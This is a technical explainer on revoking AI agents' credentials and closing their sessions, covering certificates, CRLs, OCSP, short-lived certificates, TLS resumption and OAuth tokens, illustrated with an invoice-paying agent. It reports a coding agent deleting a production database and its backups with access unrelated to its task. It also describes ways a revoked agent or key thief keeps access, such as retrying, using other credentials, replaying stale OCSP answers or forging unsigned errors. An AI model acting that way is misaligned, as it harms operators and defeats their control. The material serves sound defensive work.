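# Revoking an AI agent's credentials when runtime signals show risk

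## Agent credentials and the steps from a risk signal to a blocked action

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or booking a payment. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe agents as systems that make decisions and act with limited human supervision. A tool that holds anything of value normally requires a credential before it accepts a request. A credential is data that proves the agent's identity or authority, such as a certificate with its private key, an access token or an API key.

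Revocation is the permanent withdrawal of a credential before it expires. An operator may revoke an agent's credential when an attacker has taken over the agent or when the agent has begun to act outside its authority. The main difficulty is timing. An operator can revoke a credential in seconds, but some services may still accept it minutes later because notice of the revocation is sent separately from the credential. Work that the agent has already delegated can also finish without the credential.

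### One tool call from start to finish

A hypothetical company uses an agent to process supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and schedules a payment, making two tool calls a second.

The agent holds a private key, a secret that lets it produce signatures nobody else can. It also holds an X.509 certificate, a statement that binds the matching public key to a name for a stated period. The company's certificate authority (CA), the server that issues certificates, signed that statement. *RFC 5280* (Cooper et al., 2008), the Internet profile for these certificates, points out that anyone who trusts the CA's key can check the signature and dates independently, so copies of a certificate can safely pass through untrusted servers and sit in caches. This also makes revocation awkward, because revoking a certificate doesn't change its contents, and only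 fresh information from the CA can show that it has been revoked.

Scheduling one payment then takes four steps.

1. The agent connects to an authorization server, which issues access tokens under the OAuth standard. The two sides use mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, only the server presents a certificate; in mutual TLS the client presents one too, and proves during the opening handshake that it holds the private key. The authorization server returns a token that lets the agent read invoices and schedule payments for the next 15 minutes.
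2. The agent opens a second mutual-TLS connection, with the same certificate, to a gateway that stands between agents and tools. Over it the agent sends the payment request and the token.
3. The gateway checks the token and the company's rules, and allows or denies the call.
4. The gateway passes an allowed call to the payment tool, which schedules the payment and returns a result.

*RFC 8705*, the standard by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues for combining OAuth with mutual TLS, describes two ways the third step can work. If the token is self-contained and cryptographically protected, the receiving service can validate it locally. Otherwise the service checks with the authorization server whether the token is still active. The standard also lets the authorization server tie a token to the agent's certificate by recording a hash of the certificate with the token. The service must then check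 that the hash matches the certificate used on the connection, and refuse the request with an HTTP 401 error if it doesn't. A thief who copies the token but not the private key therefore cannot use it, whereas an ordinary bearer token works for anyone who has it.

Model Context Protocol (2026), a specification that many agents use to reach tools, assigns the same roles. An authorization server issues tokens, the agent's client presents them, and the tool's server accepts them. The authorization server may be a separate system.

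Authentication establishes who is calling. In the invoice example, the certificate and key do this. Authorization establishes what the caller may do, which depends on the token's scope and the gateway's rules. A caller can be authenticated without being authorized to make a particular request. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), a paper from Google's parent company Alphabet, describes a hypothetical agent with permission to read sales reports that tries to open a confidential strategy document. The agent and the person who prompted it both have valid certificates, and a check made for the application as a whole lets them through. The paper proposes a design that evaluates each action on each resource instead. The design can also impose a containment, which takes away some or all of the caller's access.

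A relying party is any service that checks a credential before accepting or rejecting a request. The authorization server, the gateway and the payment tool can each be one, and news of a revocation may reach each at a different time, or never. Campbell and colleagues let the authorization server's operator decide whether to check a certificate's revocation status at all.

Sessions complicate revocation further. A session is a period of continued access that rests on an earlier check. The invoice agent has two: the open TLS connection, whose certificate the gateway checked only at the start, and the 15 minutes of access that the token grants. The tool protocol no longer adds its own session. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol moved to a stateless model of single requests and responses. If the CA revokes the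 certificate, the open connection can continue and the token can remain valid until it expires. If the authorization server revokes only the token, the agent can use its certificate to get another. To cut off the agent's access, an operator has to stop both credentials from being accepted and close any open connections.

### What each measure stops, and what it leaves running

Only expiry withdraws a credential without anyone having to act. A certificate's signed contents include its end date, so a relying party can refuse it after that date without being notified. Suspension is temporary. For example, the company might block the invoice agent while a clerk telephones a supplier, then lift the block without issuing a new credential. Revocation is permanent, and the agent needs a new credential before it can work again. Cooper et al. list grounds for revocation such as a change of name, the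 end of the holder's association with the certificate authority (CA), and known or suspected compromise of the private key. The CA announces the withdrawal through a certificate revocation list (CRL) or an online status service such as OCSP. With a CRL, the news may take an hour, a day or a week to arrive.

Removing a permission is narrower. The invoice agent could still read invoices under its own name but could no longer schedule payments. Stopping the process ends the program on the machine where it runs but leaves the agent's credentials valid, so a restarted copy or an attacker who has taken the key could still use them.

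Revoking a credential does not stop the agent from running. Its requests are refused, but it may retry, look for another route or use another credential within its reach. This last possibility is a practical worry. In 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, an American company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* relays the founder's account that the deletion took nine seconds and that the agent was supposed to be doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it. The founder also says, in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, that the access the agent used had nothing to do with its task. Revoking the credential meant for the test environment would have left that access in place.

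Revoking the right token a minute later would not have restored the deleted data either. Railway later recovered the data and has since changed its interface so that a deletion can be reversed for 48 hours. Whether a completed action can be reversed depends on the service that carried it out.

When an agent's credentials are revoked, a service may already have accepted work from the agent but not yet finished it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) constructs a case in which three stop measures succeed but the agent's action still takes effect. A controller receives confirmation that a cancellation request succeeded, revokes the agent's token and sees the local process exit. But a queue had already accepted a message from the agent, and a remote worker later acts on it. For the invoice agent, this message would be a payment order waiting for the evening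 bank run.

Zhu and Wang's remedy includes a "fence", a barrier at the point where a service commits the effect. In their tests, which involved no real providers, two runs that only cancelled the task and one that only withdrew authority at its source accepted a late effect that the agent had scheduled earlier. Two runs that added the fence rejected it. The sample is tiny, but it is enough to show the mechanism.

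### The exposure window

The exposure window lasts from the first harmful act until the agent can cause no further effect. It consists of six steps, which the table shows for the invoice example with invented delays.

| Step | What happens | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Monitoring software flags payments to a bank account that is not on the supplier list | 30 seconds after the first such payment |
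| Decision | The engineer on call reads the alert and orders revocation | 9 minutes |
| Revocation at the issuer | The CA and the authorization server record the withdrawal | 10 seconds |
| Delivery | The gateway picks up the new status at its next five-minute check | up to 5 minutes |
| Enforcement | The gateway closes the open connection and starts to refuse calls | 20 seconds |
| End of effects | The payment tool cancels or completes the orders it had already accepted | until the evening bank run |

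If the steps run one after another, the window is the sum of their delays:

*W* = *d*(signal) + *d*(decision) + *d*(issuer) + *d*(delivery) + *d*(enforcement) + *d*(effects)

New calls stop at enforcement, so the number of calls the agent can still make is its call rate multiplied by the sum of the first five delays. In the table, these delays add up to 15 minutes in the worst case, which allows 1,800 calls at two calls a second. At the same rate, a total of 60 seconds allows 120 calls, and 300 milliseconds allows 0.6 of a call. With a 300-millisecond delay, the next call is usually blocked, but the harmful call that started the process has already gone through.

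If the company replaces the engineer, who takes nine minutes, with a software rule that decides in one second, the total delay falls to 361 seconds. The agent can still make 722 calls in that time, because the gateway's five-minute check now accounts for most of the delay. If the decision also reaches the gateway within a second, the total drops to 62 seconds and 124 calls. Getting close to 300 milliseconds would probably require the gateway to recognise the problem and refuse the call itself, without first sending a message elsewhere.

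*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) explains that tool gateways cache the authority that agents present to them, and it divides the path from the issuer's record to the prevented effect into six stages. A gateway that misses a revocation update goes on allowing calls. If there are several gateways, the slowest one determines how long revocation takes. A deployment may have many places to update, because *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that the trust relationships around agent tools can cross several systems, services and organisations.

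Call counts are a better measure of an agent's opportunities to do damage than of the damage itself. The invoice agent might spend most of 1,800 calls reading documents, while PocketOS lost its database to a single call.

### Why delay costs more with agents than with people

The most obvious reason is speed. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, examined logs from a Harvard research computing cluster for July 7 to August 1, 2026, and separated commands issued by coding agents from those typed by people. Agents issued a median of 3.53 calls a minute and people 0.17, a ratio of about 21. At those rates, an agent makes about 53 calls during a 15-minute delay and a person makes two or three. The comparison is imperfect, since the people who use agents may differ from those who do not, and sampling the running processes at a fixed rate misses very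 short commands. The invented invoice agent, at 120 calls a minute, works about 34 times as fast as the median agent in these logs, so its totals are at the high end of the range.

*Human-Less LLM Serving (2026)*, a paper on the computing load that agents create, attributes the gap between an agent's requests to the time its tools take to respond, with no pause for a person to think. An agent with fast tools will therefore send requests in quick succession. The traces the paper cites show a median gap near zero for agents working in a closed loop, compared with two to five seconds for interactive human use.

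An agent may also start sub-agents and hand them part of its task, each with its own authority, so the operator has several callers to stop. Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, observes that an agent given the same task twice may start a sub-agent on one run and none on the next, so a list of credentials drawn up in advance can be wrong when it is needed. The credential design that Artis wrote and promotes allows an operator to revoke a single token, everything one agent holds, everything issued for one task, or a whole chain of delegation. Its stated time for spreading a revocation is under 30 seconds. At the invoice agent's rate, each caller still running could make up to 60 calls in that time.

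The third difficulty is that an agent chooses its actions while it runs. An administrator can give a conventional program exactly the permissions its code requires. Booth and colleagues invite comment on how to do the same for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. In Artis's view, many organisations respond by granting credentials broad enough to cover every path the agent might take, so each minute of delay exposes everything those credentials cover. An agent's access can also grow unnoticed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments without anyone deploying new code.

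Short credential lifetimes limit some of this exposure without any revocation. Artis gives a hypothetical example of 100 agents that finish each task in two minutes but hold tokens valid for 15. Each token stays valid for 13 minutes after its task ends, which gives a thief who can use it time for 1,560 calls at two calls a second. Artis puts the total of this extra time at 21,666 agent-hours a day, assuming each agent completes 1,000 tasks a day. An agent doing two-minute tasks one at a time can complete only 720, which lowers the total to 15,600 agent-hours.

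## Making a certificate revocable before it is needed

An operator who must revoke the invoice agent's certificate quickly depends on decisions colleagues made much earlier. When the CA issued the certificate, it set the expiry date and included or omitted an address where relying parties can check the certificate's status. Whoever set up the gateway decided whether it uses that address, how long it caches an answer, and what it does when it gets none. These decisions account for the issuer's delay and most of the delivery delay in the exposure window.

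### Publishing a list of revoked certificates

The simplest way to announce a revocation is a CRL, which the CA signs and puts on a server for relying parties to download. RFC 5280 (Cooper et al.) defines the contents of a CRL. For the invoice agent, the process has four steps.

1. The engineer gives the CA the certificate's serial number, which no other certificate from that CA shares. The list will identify the certificate by this number, so the company needs a current record of which agent holds which serial number.
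2. The CA records the date of the revocation and, where it can, a code for the reason.
3. The CA signs a new list. It contains a sequence number, the time of issue (thisUpdate) and the time by which the next list will appear (nextUpdate).
4. The gateway downloads the list, checks the signature, and refuses any certificate whose serial number appears there.

A CA must publish a new revocation list by the current list's nextUpdate time, and may publish one earlier. If it issues an emergency list at noon, a gateway whose current list is valid until midnight may not fetch the new one until then. A company that controls both the CA and the gateways can configure the gateways to download the list every few minutes, but this helps only if the CA publishes a new list after each revocation.

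Frequent downloads of a long list use a lot of bandwidth, so a CA can publish delta CRLs between the full ones. A delta CRL contains only the changes since an earlier full list, called the base. Suppose the CA publishes list 40 at midnight and a delta every ten minutes. At half past midnight, a gateway that holds list 40 fetches delta 43, adds its entries, and has the equivalent of a complete list for that moment. Both files must come from the same issuer and cover the same certificates and revocation reasons. The gateway's list must also be at least as recent as the delta's base and have a lower number than the delta. The longest wait drops from 24 hours to about ten minutes for software that supports deltas, while a gateway without that support keeps using the midnight list.

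The reason code is worth choosing before an incident. Cooper et al. define ten codes, and none describes a program that still holds its own key but now follows an attacker's instructions. If somebody has copied the private key, keyCompromise fits. For an agent that misuses a certificate it legitimately holds, the closest code is probably privilegeWithdrawn. Entrust's *Use of CRL Reason Codes Updated* (2023), a commercial CA's guidance on public web certificates, applies that code to misused certificates and to breaches of the subscriber agreement.

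The reason code can also determine where a revocation is published. A CA may list key compromises at one address and routine revocations at another, so a gateway that downloads only one list will miss the revocations on the other. An entry can also include an invalidity date, when the problem is known or suspected to have begun, which may be earlier than the revocation. Accountants could use this date to decide how far back to review the invoice agent's payments.

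### Asking about one certificate at a time

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the list with a query about a single certificate. *PKIX OCSP* (Santesson, 2013) gives high-value funds transfers as an example of business that may need more timely information than a periodic list provides. The gateway sends the certificate's serial number and hashes that identify the issuing CA. A server called a responder, which the CA runs or authorises, returns a signed status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The gateway waits for the answer before accepting the certificate.

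A "good" answer means only that the CA has not revoked a current certificate with that serial number. It doesn't prove that the CA ever issued one. The gateway still has to check the certificate's signature and dates itself. An "unknown" answer means that the responder has no information about the certificate, usually because it doesn't serve that CA, and the gateway may try another source.

The answer may also be old. Responders can sign answers in advance, and an answer normally includes a nextUpdate time, and a client can keep using the answer until then. *The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile for High-Volume Environments*, by Ito, Wilson and colleagues, requires clients to store valid answers and lets them bypass intermediate caches only after receiving an expired one. Its worked example uses an answer valid for 48 hours. If a gateway stored such an answer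 just before a revocation and kept it until it expired, the invoice agent could make 345,600 more calls, even though the responder had updated its records within a minute.

Leaving nextUpdate out doesn't reliably solve this. Under Santesson's rules, a missing nextUpdate means newer information is always available, but Ito and colleagues require clients to reject an answer without one. A company with its own CA is better off setting nextUpdate one to a few minutes ahead and testing that its gateways respect it.

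A client can also put a random number, called a nonce, in its query and check for the same number in the reply. A match proves that the responder signed the reply after receiving the query. Responders that prepare answers in advance can't include the client's nonce, so Ito and colleagues make nonces optional. A client that gets no nonce back relies on the dates in the reply, and an attacker on the network can then replay an old "good" answer until it expires.

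With OCSP stapling, the party that presents a certificate obtains the signed OCSP answer and attaches it during the TLS handshake, which saves the relying party a query. An agent under suspicion can't forge the responder's signature, but it can keep presenting the last "good" answer until nextUpdate. A gateway that accepts stapled answers from agents therefore needs a short limit on their age. The gateway also gets no newer answer through stapling while the connection stays open.

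### Suspending a certificate and lifting the suspension

To suspend a certificate, the CA adds it to its CRL with the reason code certificateHold. While the entry remains, relying parties refuse the certificate as if it were permanently revoked, and an OCSP responder returns "revoked". To lift the hold, the CA leaves the certificate off its next full CRL. In a delta CRL, a missing entry means only that nothing has changed, so Cooper et al. have the CA add an entry with the code removeFromCRL. Once the hold is lifted, an OCSP responder returns "good" again.

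Lifting a hold takes effect as slowly as placing one. Suppose a clerk needs 20 minutes to telephone a supplier, and the CA publishes one full revocation list a day. If the company places and lifts the hold between two lists, neither list shows it and the agent keeps working throughout. If a list is published during those 20 minutes, the gateway may keep refusing the agent for almost a day after the clerk has cleared it. A hold that short needs short-lived OCSP responses or a block at the gateway.

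Monitoring software shouldn't treat every certificateHold as a suspension ordered by an operator. Under Santesson's rules, a responder that returns "revoked" for a certificate the CA never issued must also give certificateHold as the reason and 1 January 1970 as the revocation date.

### What the rules for public websites require

Public web CAs can't suspend certificates this way because the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, forbids certificateHold for the TLS certificates that browsers trust by default. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, quotes the ban in its guidance on revocation reasons, and Entrust also lists certificateHold as not allowed.

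The rules give CAs time to revoke a certificate. In 2018 a public CA had 24 hours to revoke after identifying any of 15 problems with a certificate, and CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) extended the deadline for less urgent cases. According to *Certificate Revocation*, a guide by the security company InfoGuard, the limit is now 24 hours or five days, depending on the problem. At two calls a second, the invoice agent could make 172,800 calls in a day or 864,000 in five days before the CA had to revoke its certificate, and delivering the revocation would take more time.

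These deadlines suit websites, and they don't bind the invoice company. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* exclude enterprises that run their own CA for internal purposes only. Such a company may use certificateHold and can set a deadline measured in seconds.

The public rules are still a useful guide to where practice is going. They have cut the maximum life of a website's certificate to 200 days, and will cut it to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Since March 2024 they have required CRLs and made OCSP optional. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit CA, switched off its OCSP service in August 2025. A design for agents that depends on OCSP therefore needs a CA that has committed to running a responder, which in practice may mean the company's own CA.

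### Letting short certificates expire

A company does not need status checks if its certificates expire sooner than news of a revocation would arrive. The CA renews each agent's certificate automatically while the agent is in good standing. To withdraw the certificate, the operator tells the CA to refuse the next renewal.

RFC 9608, published in 2024, defines an extension called noRevAvail, which a CA includes in a certificate to tell relying parties that it will publish no revocation information for that certificate. Software that recognises the extension skips the revocation check. Without the extension, a strict relying party might reject a valid certificate because it could not find the certificate's revocation status.

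SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, and SPIRE, software that implements it, are the best-known example of this approach. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes the pair as issuing short-lived identities to programs. A SPIRE server keeps a register of which programs may have which names. A helper on each machine checks a program against the register and renews its certificate well before it expires. Once an operator deletes the program's entry, the server stops issuing certificates for it, but the last one stays valid until it expires. In 2025 the default lifetime was one hour, which would allow the invoice agent 7,200 calls.

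Sharif (2026), in *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)*, a draft from April, proposes agent certificates that last between five minutes and 24 hours, with a default of one hour. Sharif rejects CRLs that refresh hourly or daily as too slow for agents that perform thousands of actions a minute. An hour-long certificate has a similar problem, since an agent performing 1,000 actions a minute would complete 60,000 before it expired. The draft does not rely on expiry alone, however, and sets a goal of revocation in under a second. It also includes a trust score that falls each hour unless the agent shows signs of good behaviour. This would gradually shut out an idle agent, but a compromised agent that still did its normal work might keep its score.

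Short lifetimes help most where the relying party doesn't check revocation at all. In 2025, this was true of Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. Its API server, through which clients control the system, had no setting to check client certificates against a CRL or an OCSP responder. An agent with a one-year certificate could keep authenticating until the certificate expired, even if its CA had revoked it. To stop the agent sooner, the operator had to remove its permissions or replace the CA that the server trusted.

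Expiry only works if the relying party checks dates, which is easy to overlook in custom software. One attack in Nguyen and Husain's simulation used an expired but otherwise valid certificate. Without a date check, the attack failed in 54% of trials, and only because the AI model happened to refuse the request. With the check, it failed every time.

### Comparing four designs for the invoice agent

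The table measures from the time the CA records the revocation or the refusal to renew. Its figures apply when the gateway checks the certificate on every call, the systems' clocks are synchronized, and the agent makes two calls a second, day and night. The last column shows how long the CA or responder can be down before a gateway that requires current information stops the agent.

| Design | Longest delay | Calls in that time | Routine load | Outage it can ride out |
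|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CRL every 24 hours | 24 hours | 172,800 | 1 download a day for each gateway | up to 24 hours |
| OCSP query on every call, status updated within 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 120 | 172,800 queries a day for each agent | none |
| The same OCSP service, with answers stored for up to 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 720 | 288 queries a day for each agent at each gateway | up to 5 minutes |
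| 5-minute certificate, renewed halfway through its life | 5 minutes | 600 | 576 new certificates a day for each agent | 2.5 to 5 minutes |

The CRL adds little load because one download covers every agent, but its delay is far too long for an agent that schedules payments. Uncached OCSP is the fastest option in the table, but a company with 100 such agents would send its responder 200 queries a second, and every tool call would wait for a reply. The five-minute certificate puts the load on the CA instead, which would have to issue 57,600 certificates a day for 100 agents, or about two every three seconds, regardless of the number of gateways.

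Clock settings can invalidate the last row. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) recommends that relying parties tolerate at most five minutes of clock difference. A gateway that used the full allowance would accept a five-minute certificate for ten minutes, or 1,200 calls. With certificates this short, the company needs well-synchronised clocks and a tolerance of a few seconds.

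The check on each call takes little time if the gateway already has the certificate's status in memory. Nguyen and Husain measured about 174 microseconds per request for all their enforcement steps, including certificate and revocation checks. Their simulation ran as a single process, so the figure doesn't include a network query to a responder. Their one revocation test withdrew trust from a whole partner organisation rather than a single agent.

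For a company that runs its own CA, certificates that expire after a few minutes are probably the safest starting point. They stop working even where someone forgot to turn on revocation checks, provided the relying party's software checks expiry dates. The company can then add OCSP or a direct block at the gateways that handle payments, where five minutes is too long to leave a risky agent with access.

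### When the gateway cannot learn the status

A gateway needs a rule for when it can't get a certificate's current status. It can fail open and allow the request, or fail closed and refuse it. OCSP as Santesson describes it fails closed, because the client suspends acceptance of the certificate until it gets a response. Ito and colleagues let the client try the CRL after the responder has failed to answer a set number of times, so a temporary fault needn't immediately cause a refusal.

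A gateway that fails open is weak against a deliberate attacker. Someone who has stolen the invoice agent's key can keep using it after the CA has revoked the certificate if they can block traffic between the gateway and the responder. Forging an error may be enough, because OCSP error messages such as "try later" are unsigned. An attacker on the network path can fake one, and a gateway that treats errors as permission will let the call through.

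Failing closed has a different drawback, because a fault at the responder stops every agent that depends on it. If the responder is available 99.9% of the time and the gateway queries it on every call, it will be down for an average of about 86 seconds a day. That means 173 refused calls for the invoice agent, and the company's other agents stop at the same moments. A fail-open gateway would let those 173 calls through unchecked. On most days that would do no harm, since nobody has revoked anything, but an attacker who can cause an outage will do so when a revoked certificate would otherwise be refused.

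If the gateway can reuse a stored status answer for five minutes, many brief faults won't force it to choose between failing open and failing closed, but a real revocation will take longer to take effect. The company can also set the rule by type of action, so that an agent whose status is unknown can still read invoices but can't schedule payments. A late payment is usually easier to fix than a fraudulent one, which is a reason to fail closed for any action that moves money.

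Some gateways fail open without anyone having chosen it. If a gateway can't download a new CRL, it may go on using the expired one and accept certificates revoked after that list was issued. A Rust certificate-checking library, whose source code is on Docs.rs, contains a function that returns an error once a list's nextUpdate time has passed. An engineer should confirm that the gateway's own software runs a similar check. Cooper et al. also forbid software to rely on a list with a critical extension it can't process, so such a list leaves the gateway without new revocation information, just as a failed download would.

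Short-lived certificates always fail closed, and no setting changes this. If the CA stays down until an agent's certificate expires, the agent stops. The company therefore has to run the CA's issuing service as reliably as it runs the agents.

### Testing a certificate profile written for agents

Sharif's X.509 profile, dated 31 July 2026, combines several of these mechanisms in a certificate designed for agents. It is an individual draft by an author at the company CyberSecAI and expires in January 2027. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes such drafts on its site but has not endorsed this one. The profile is still a useful test case because it gives specific numbers and rules that an operator can try on the invoice agent.

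The profile adds an extension called AgentIdentity to an ordinary X.509 certificate. The extension records the agent's owner, its permitted capabilities, a trust level and, optionally, the address of a kill switch. Each trust level includes the actions of the levels below it.

| Level | Name | Actions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | reading, listing, monitoring |
| 1 | Registered | searching, classifying, summarising, sending alerts |
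| 2 | Verified | creating and updating records, sending messages, calling other services |
| 3 | Trusted | payments, transfers, purchases |
| 4 | Critical | deployment, deletion, large payments, all with human approval |

The invoice agent would need level 3 and the capability "pay". The level in the certificate is a maximum. The platform running the agent may hold it to a lower level while it works, which could serve as a quick partial restriction. But a payment tool outside the platform would still read level 3 in the certificate, so the restriction would work only for calls that the platform controls.

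Sharif requires CAs to mark the extension non-critical, so existing software that doesn't recognize it can accept the certificate without reading the trust level or the capabilities. Even software written for the profile may miss the extension, because the draft gives AgentIdentity different numerical identifiers in two places. A gateway that looked for one would miss the extension in a certificate that used the other and, since the extension is non-critical, might report no error.

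The recommended certificate lifetimes are 1 to 24 hours for an agent created for one task, 7 to 30 days for one that lasts a session, and 90 to 365 days for a permanent one. The 365-day limit is well above the 200 days now allowed for public website certificates, and far above the one-hour default that Sharif proposed in April. If a relying party never checked whether the certificate had been revoked, a thief with the invoice agent's key could make about 63 million calls in 365 days.

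Sharif relies on frequent status checks to make up for this, recommending that relying parties query OCSP on every interaction and that CAs update their OCSP responses within 60 seconds of a revocation. If everyone followed both recommendations and nobody stored answers, the invoice agent could make 120 calls after the revocation. But the draft sets no limit on nextUpdate. Even if the responder updated its records within 60 seconds, a gateway could keep using a stored "good" answer for a day or two and still technically have checked on every call. Sharif also lets relying parties use a CRL instead, which could bring back the 24-hour delay. An operator who adopts the profile should add a maximum age for status answers, perhaps one minute for agents that can make payments.

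The kill switch works separately from the CA. An authorised person or program sends a signed request containing the certificate's serial number to the address in the certificate (killSwitchURI). The platform must immediately halt all of the agent's operations, mark the agent as revoked in its own records, and log who gave the order and why. It should also notify the CA. The order can't be reversed during the certificate's life, so the agent needs a new certificate before it can work again. A false alarm about the invoice agent would therefore require at least a reissue, even if the clerk cleared it up in 20 minutes.

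A thief who has copied an agent's key can keep using it after the platform's kill switch has halted the agent. The thief loses access only when relying parties learn that the certificate is no longer valid. Sharif recommends, but does not require, that the platform notify the CA, so the operator should separately ask the CA to revoke the certificate as well as triggering the kill switch.

If the platform can't reach an agent's kill switch address, it must treat the agent as revoked. Sharif's reasoning is sound, since an attacker could otherwise keep a compromised agent running by disabling the switch. But the rule can also stop agents that have done nothing wrong. If 100 healthy agents share one address and a network fault cuts it off, all 100 must stop. Anyone able to flood that address with traffic could also stop them on purpose. Sharif advises high availability and separate hosting, which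 reduces the risk but adds a network link that can fail.

The draft leaves the operator to decide how often to test the address and how long a grace period to allow before the agents stop. It also doesn't make clear whether agents may resume once the address is back or each needs a new certificate, as it would after a real kill order. A trial should deliberately cut off the address while test agents are running, and record how soon they stop and what it takes to restart them.

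Another gap is that revoking an agent's certificate does not revoke its sub-agents' certificates. In an ordinary certificate hierarchy, revoking a CA's certificate also undermines the certificates it signed. Mozilla, for example, treats every certificate signed by a revoked intermediate CA as revoked once that CA is on its central blocklist. But Sharif rightly forbids agents to sign certificates, so the CA, not the parent agent, signs a sub-agent's certificate. If the invoice agent creates a sub-agent to read attachments and the company then revokes the invoice agent's certificate, the sub-agent's certificate still passes the normal signature and date checks.

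Relying parties are supposed to close this gap by checking every agent in the delegation chain. To do that, they need to know who the parent is, but the AgentIdentity structure has no field for it. The draft mentions a ledger kept by the platform as an alternative, and reserves an identifier for a separate delegation extension without defining its contents. Sharif's April draft had a field for a hash of the parent's certificate, which would let a relying party identify the parent and look up its status. Under the July profile, the company has to keep its own record of parents and children and revoke each child's certificate by serial number.

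## Ending a session that is already open

Revoking the invoice agent's certificate doesn't close a connection that is already open. The agent may also be able to reconnect without presenting the certificate, and it may hold tokens that services accept without checking with the issuer. An operator has to block all three kinds of access, and the order matters because the agent can often use one working credential to get another.

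### Why an open connection outlives its certificate

*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), a minor revision that replaces RFC 8446, sets the current rules for the protocol. The agent uses its certificate once in a mutual-TLS handshake.

1. The agent and the gateway exchange fresh public values and compute a shared secret from them.
2. The gateway sends its own certificate and asks for the agent's.
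3. The agent sends its certificate and signs the handshake so far, which proves that it holds the private key.
4. The gateway checks the signature and the certificate. If someone has turned on revocation checking, it happens here.
5. Both sides encrypt everything that follows with traffic keys, which they compute from the shared secret and the earlier handshake messages.

TLS 1.3 doesn't use the agent's certificate to compute the traffic keys. After the handshake, the gateway identifies the agent only by whether its messages decrypt correctly, and they still do after the certificate is revoked. TLS 1.3 sets no maximum age for a connection, but it limits how much data one set of keys may protect. For the common AES-GCM cipher, the limit is about 24 million full-size records. At two records a second, the invoice agent would take about 139 days to reach it, and the two sides could then switch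 to new keys without another certificate check.

The gateway can end an open session itself. It receives the agent's certificate during the handshake, so it can store the agent's name with the connection and check that name against a list of denied agents before allowing each call. If the name is on the list, the gateway should refuse the call and close the connection.

The message a gateway uses to close a connection affects whether traffic stops in both directions. Rescorla defines an error alert called certificate_revoked, after which both sides must close the connection immediately. The ordinary closing message, close_notify, ends traffic in only one direction, so its sender can no longer send but can still read. A gateway that sent close_notify and did nothing else might keep accepting payment requests that it never answered.

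### Asking for the certificate again

Post-handshake authentication in TLS 1.3 also lets a server request a client certificate partway through a connection, if the agent's software offered this option at the start. The agent answers with a certificate and a new signature, or with an empty certificate message if it declines.

The signature proves only that the agent still holds its key. A hijacked agent does too, so the gateway still has to look up the certificate's status. Rescorla also warns servers to expect a delay before the answer, during which any number of other messages may arrive. If the gateway kept allowing calls during a ten-second wait, 20 would get through.

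HTTP/2 rules out the method. This version of the web protocol carries many requests at once over one connection, so a client with several requests open can't tell which of them prompted a demand for its certificate. *Using TLS 1.3 with HTTP/2* (Benjamin, 2020) therefore forbids servers to make such demands and requires clients to treat any they receive as a connection error. *HTTP/2* (Thomson and Benfield, 2022) replaced that document and kept the ban.

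*TLS Exported Authenticator* (Sullivan, 2022) describes a way around this. After the session has started, one side produces a proof of identity, and the application sends it to the other side. Both programs have to support this method, and the gateway would still need to check for revocation. For the invoice company, looking up the agent's name on every call is simpler.

### Reconnecting with a ticket

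Closing the connection should force the agent to present its certificate again, but session resumption can prevent this. After a handshake, the gateway may send the agent a session ticket that identifies a secret derived from that handshake. When the agent reconnects, it presents the ticket, and the two sides use the shared secret instead of exchanging certificates. HTTP/2 permits these tickets, although it forbids the gateway from requesting a certificate after the handshake.

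A ticket can last up to seven days, or 604,800 seconds. If the gateway checks for revocation only when it receives a certificate, an agent that can keep getting access tokens has time to make 1,209,600 calls before the ticket expires. The gateway may also issue new tickets on resumed connections, which could extend the original authentication indefinitely. Rescorla recommends an overall limit that takes into account the certificate's lifetime, the likelihood of revocation and the time since the client last signed with its key.

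A company that issues five-minute certificates should therefore allow resumption for at most five minutes after the last full handshake, and never past the certificate's expiry. Seven-day tickets would remove most of the protection that the short certificates provide. The company could instead turn resumption off for agents. Each reconnection would then need a full handshake, which adds little overhead for an agent that keeps one connection open for long periods.

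An operator can cancel some tickets by deleting the entry they refer to in the gateway's database. Other tickets contain the session data in encrypted form, so there is no entry to delete. For these, the gateway can check the agent's name in the ticket against the deny list, or it can discard the key that encrypts the tickets. Discarding the key cancels every client's tickets, but clients in good standing only have to perform a full handshake. If several gateways share the key, all of them must discard it.

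The agent may hold several tickets and can use one to open another connection while its first is still open. An operator who closes only the connection that triggered the alarm may therefore leave others running.

### Tokens the agent already holds

If the gateway looks up the agent's access token on each call, revocation can be quick. Under RFC 7662, the OAuth standard for token introspection, the gateway sends the token to the authorization server, which replies with an "active" field set to true or false. After a revocation, the next reply sets the field to false. As with OCSP, storing each answer reduces the number of queries but delays when the revocation takes effect.

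If the gateway validates self-contained tokens locally, revoking a token at the authorization server does not stop the gateway from accepting it. The company can issue tokens that last only a minute, or have the gateway keep a list of revoked token identifiers and remove each one when its token expires. The company could also replace the key that signs the tokens, but that would invalidate every agent's tokens.

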